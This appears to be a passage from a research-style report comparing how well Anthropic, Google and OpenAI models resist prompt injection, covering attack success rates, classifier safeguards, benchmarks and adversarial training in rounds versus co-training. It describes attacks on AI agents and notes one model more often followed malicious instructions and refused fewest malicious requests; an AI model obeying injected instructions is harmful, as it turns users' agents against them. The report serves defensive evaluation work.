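The improvement from one model to the next is large in every test. The coding result calls for some caution because the attacker learned on earlier models before Anthropic applied it to Opus 5, although Anthropic classes the test as adaptive. This setup is closer to Google's first test of Gemini 2.5, which gave 18%, than to the one that gave 94.6%. An attacker tuned to Opus 5 would probably do better.

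The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about two thirds of the scenarios, so the model's weaknesses must be concentrated in some of them.

The safeguards in the browser test were a system called auto mode, which uses probes to look for injections in what the model reads and a classifier to block dangerous actions. No attack got past both on Opus 5, although 0 successes out of 129 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Anthropic does not say whether the attackers could tune their injections to auto mode. It also gives no false-alarm rate alongside these results, which developers would want in order to judge how often auto mode blocks legitimate work.

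Safeguards this strong can make a product look secure even when the model isn't. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, also failed in none of the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode, but attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time without auto mode. Robustness also does not reliably improve from one release to the next. VentureBeat reported a rate of only 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview, apparently on the same test.

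Attack success rates also vary a lot with the task. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment, while a single attack through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate through the graphical interface rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

Anthropic compared Claude with other companies' models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude had no advantage from safeguards, because Anthropic tested it without extra ones and tested the other models through their public services, which may have had some. However, the benchmark used a fixed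 set of attacks that were not adapted to each model during testing.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But its summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and in the agent tests it refused the smallest share of malicious requests of any model compared. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports another improvement for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, from October.

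### How much of the improvement comes from training

None of the three developers has answered this question by publishing a comparison of two copies of the same model, one trained with adversarial data and one without. They compare successive releases, which also differ in size, general training and reasoning ability, and these differences could make adversarial training look more or less effective than it is. Shi and colleagues, who have tested versions of Gemini since early 2024, found that a model can become easier to hijack as it gets better at following instructions. They think this partly explains why TAP remained so effective against Gemini 2.5. If so, comparing generations understates what the training achieved. But a model that reasons better might also be better at spotting injections even without adversarial training.

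A developer could run a controlled comparison by fine-tuning one checkpoint twice, with and without adversarial training. Google has probably done something similar, because Shi and colleagues say that coworkers agreed to include their data in Gemini's training after seeing that it did not harm general performance. Developers can much more easily publish results with and without a classifier, because they can switch it off. This may be why we know more about the effect of safeguards than of training.

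The figures are also hard to compare across companies. Google reports how widely a single injection works, Anthropic reports attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, and OpenAI often reports a robustness score, where higher is better. Each developer also chooses its own scenarios, the attacker's budget and when to replace a test. Anthropic retired one Gray Swan benchmark because its models were close to the maximum score, which was reasonable but makes progress harder to follow.

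Most of these tests are private. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place within the companies that build the models. The outside evidence gives some support to Anthropic's claims. In Gray Swan's December tracker, Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, but it is not entirely independent of the industry, since it also supplied the attacker for Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests.

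### Repeated rounds or simultaneous co-training

All three companies describe repeated rounds of attack and training. Google attacked one version of Gemini and trained the next on the results, and Anthropic collects successful attacks to use in training later models. This process resembles MART more than Self-RedTeam or AdvGame.

OpenAI comes closest to co-training. Its attacker learns by reinforcement learning, and OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker. But it describes this as a cycle of finding attacks and then defending against them, and doesn't report that the attacker keeps learning while the agent trains. Working in rounds is practical for a product because a developer can test a fixed version before releasing it, and can add attacks from human testers or real incidents to the next round, as OpenAI does. The unexplained techniques behind GPT-6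 Astra could include simultaneous co-training, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about them to tell.
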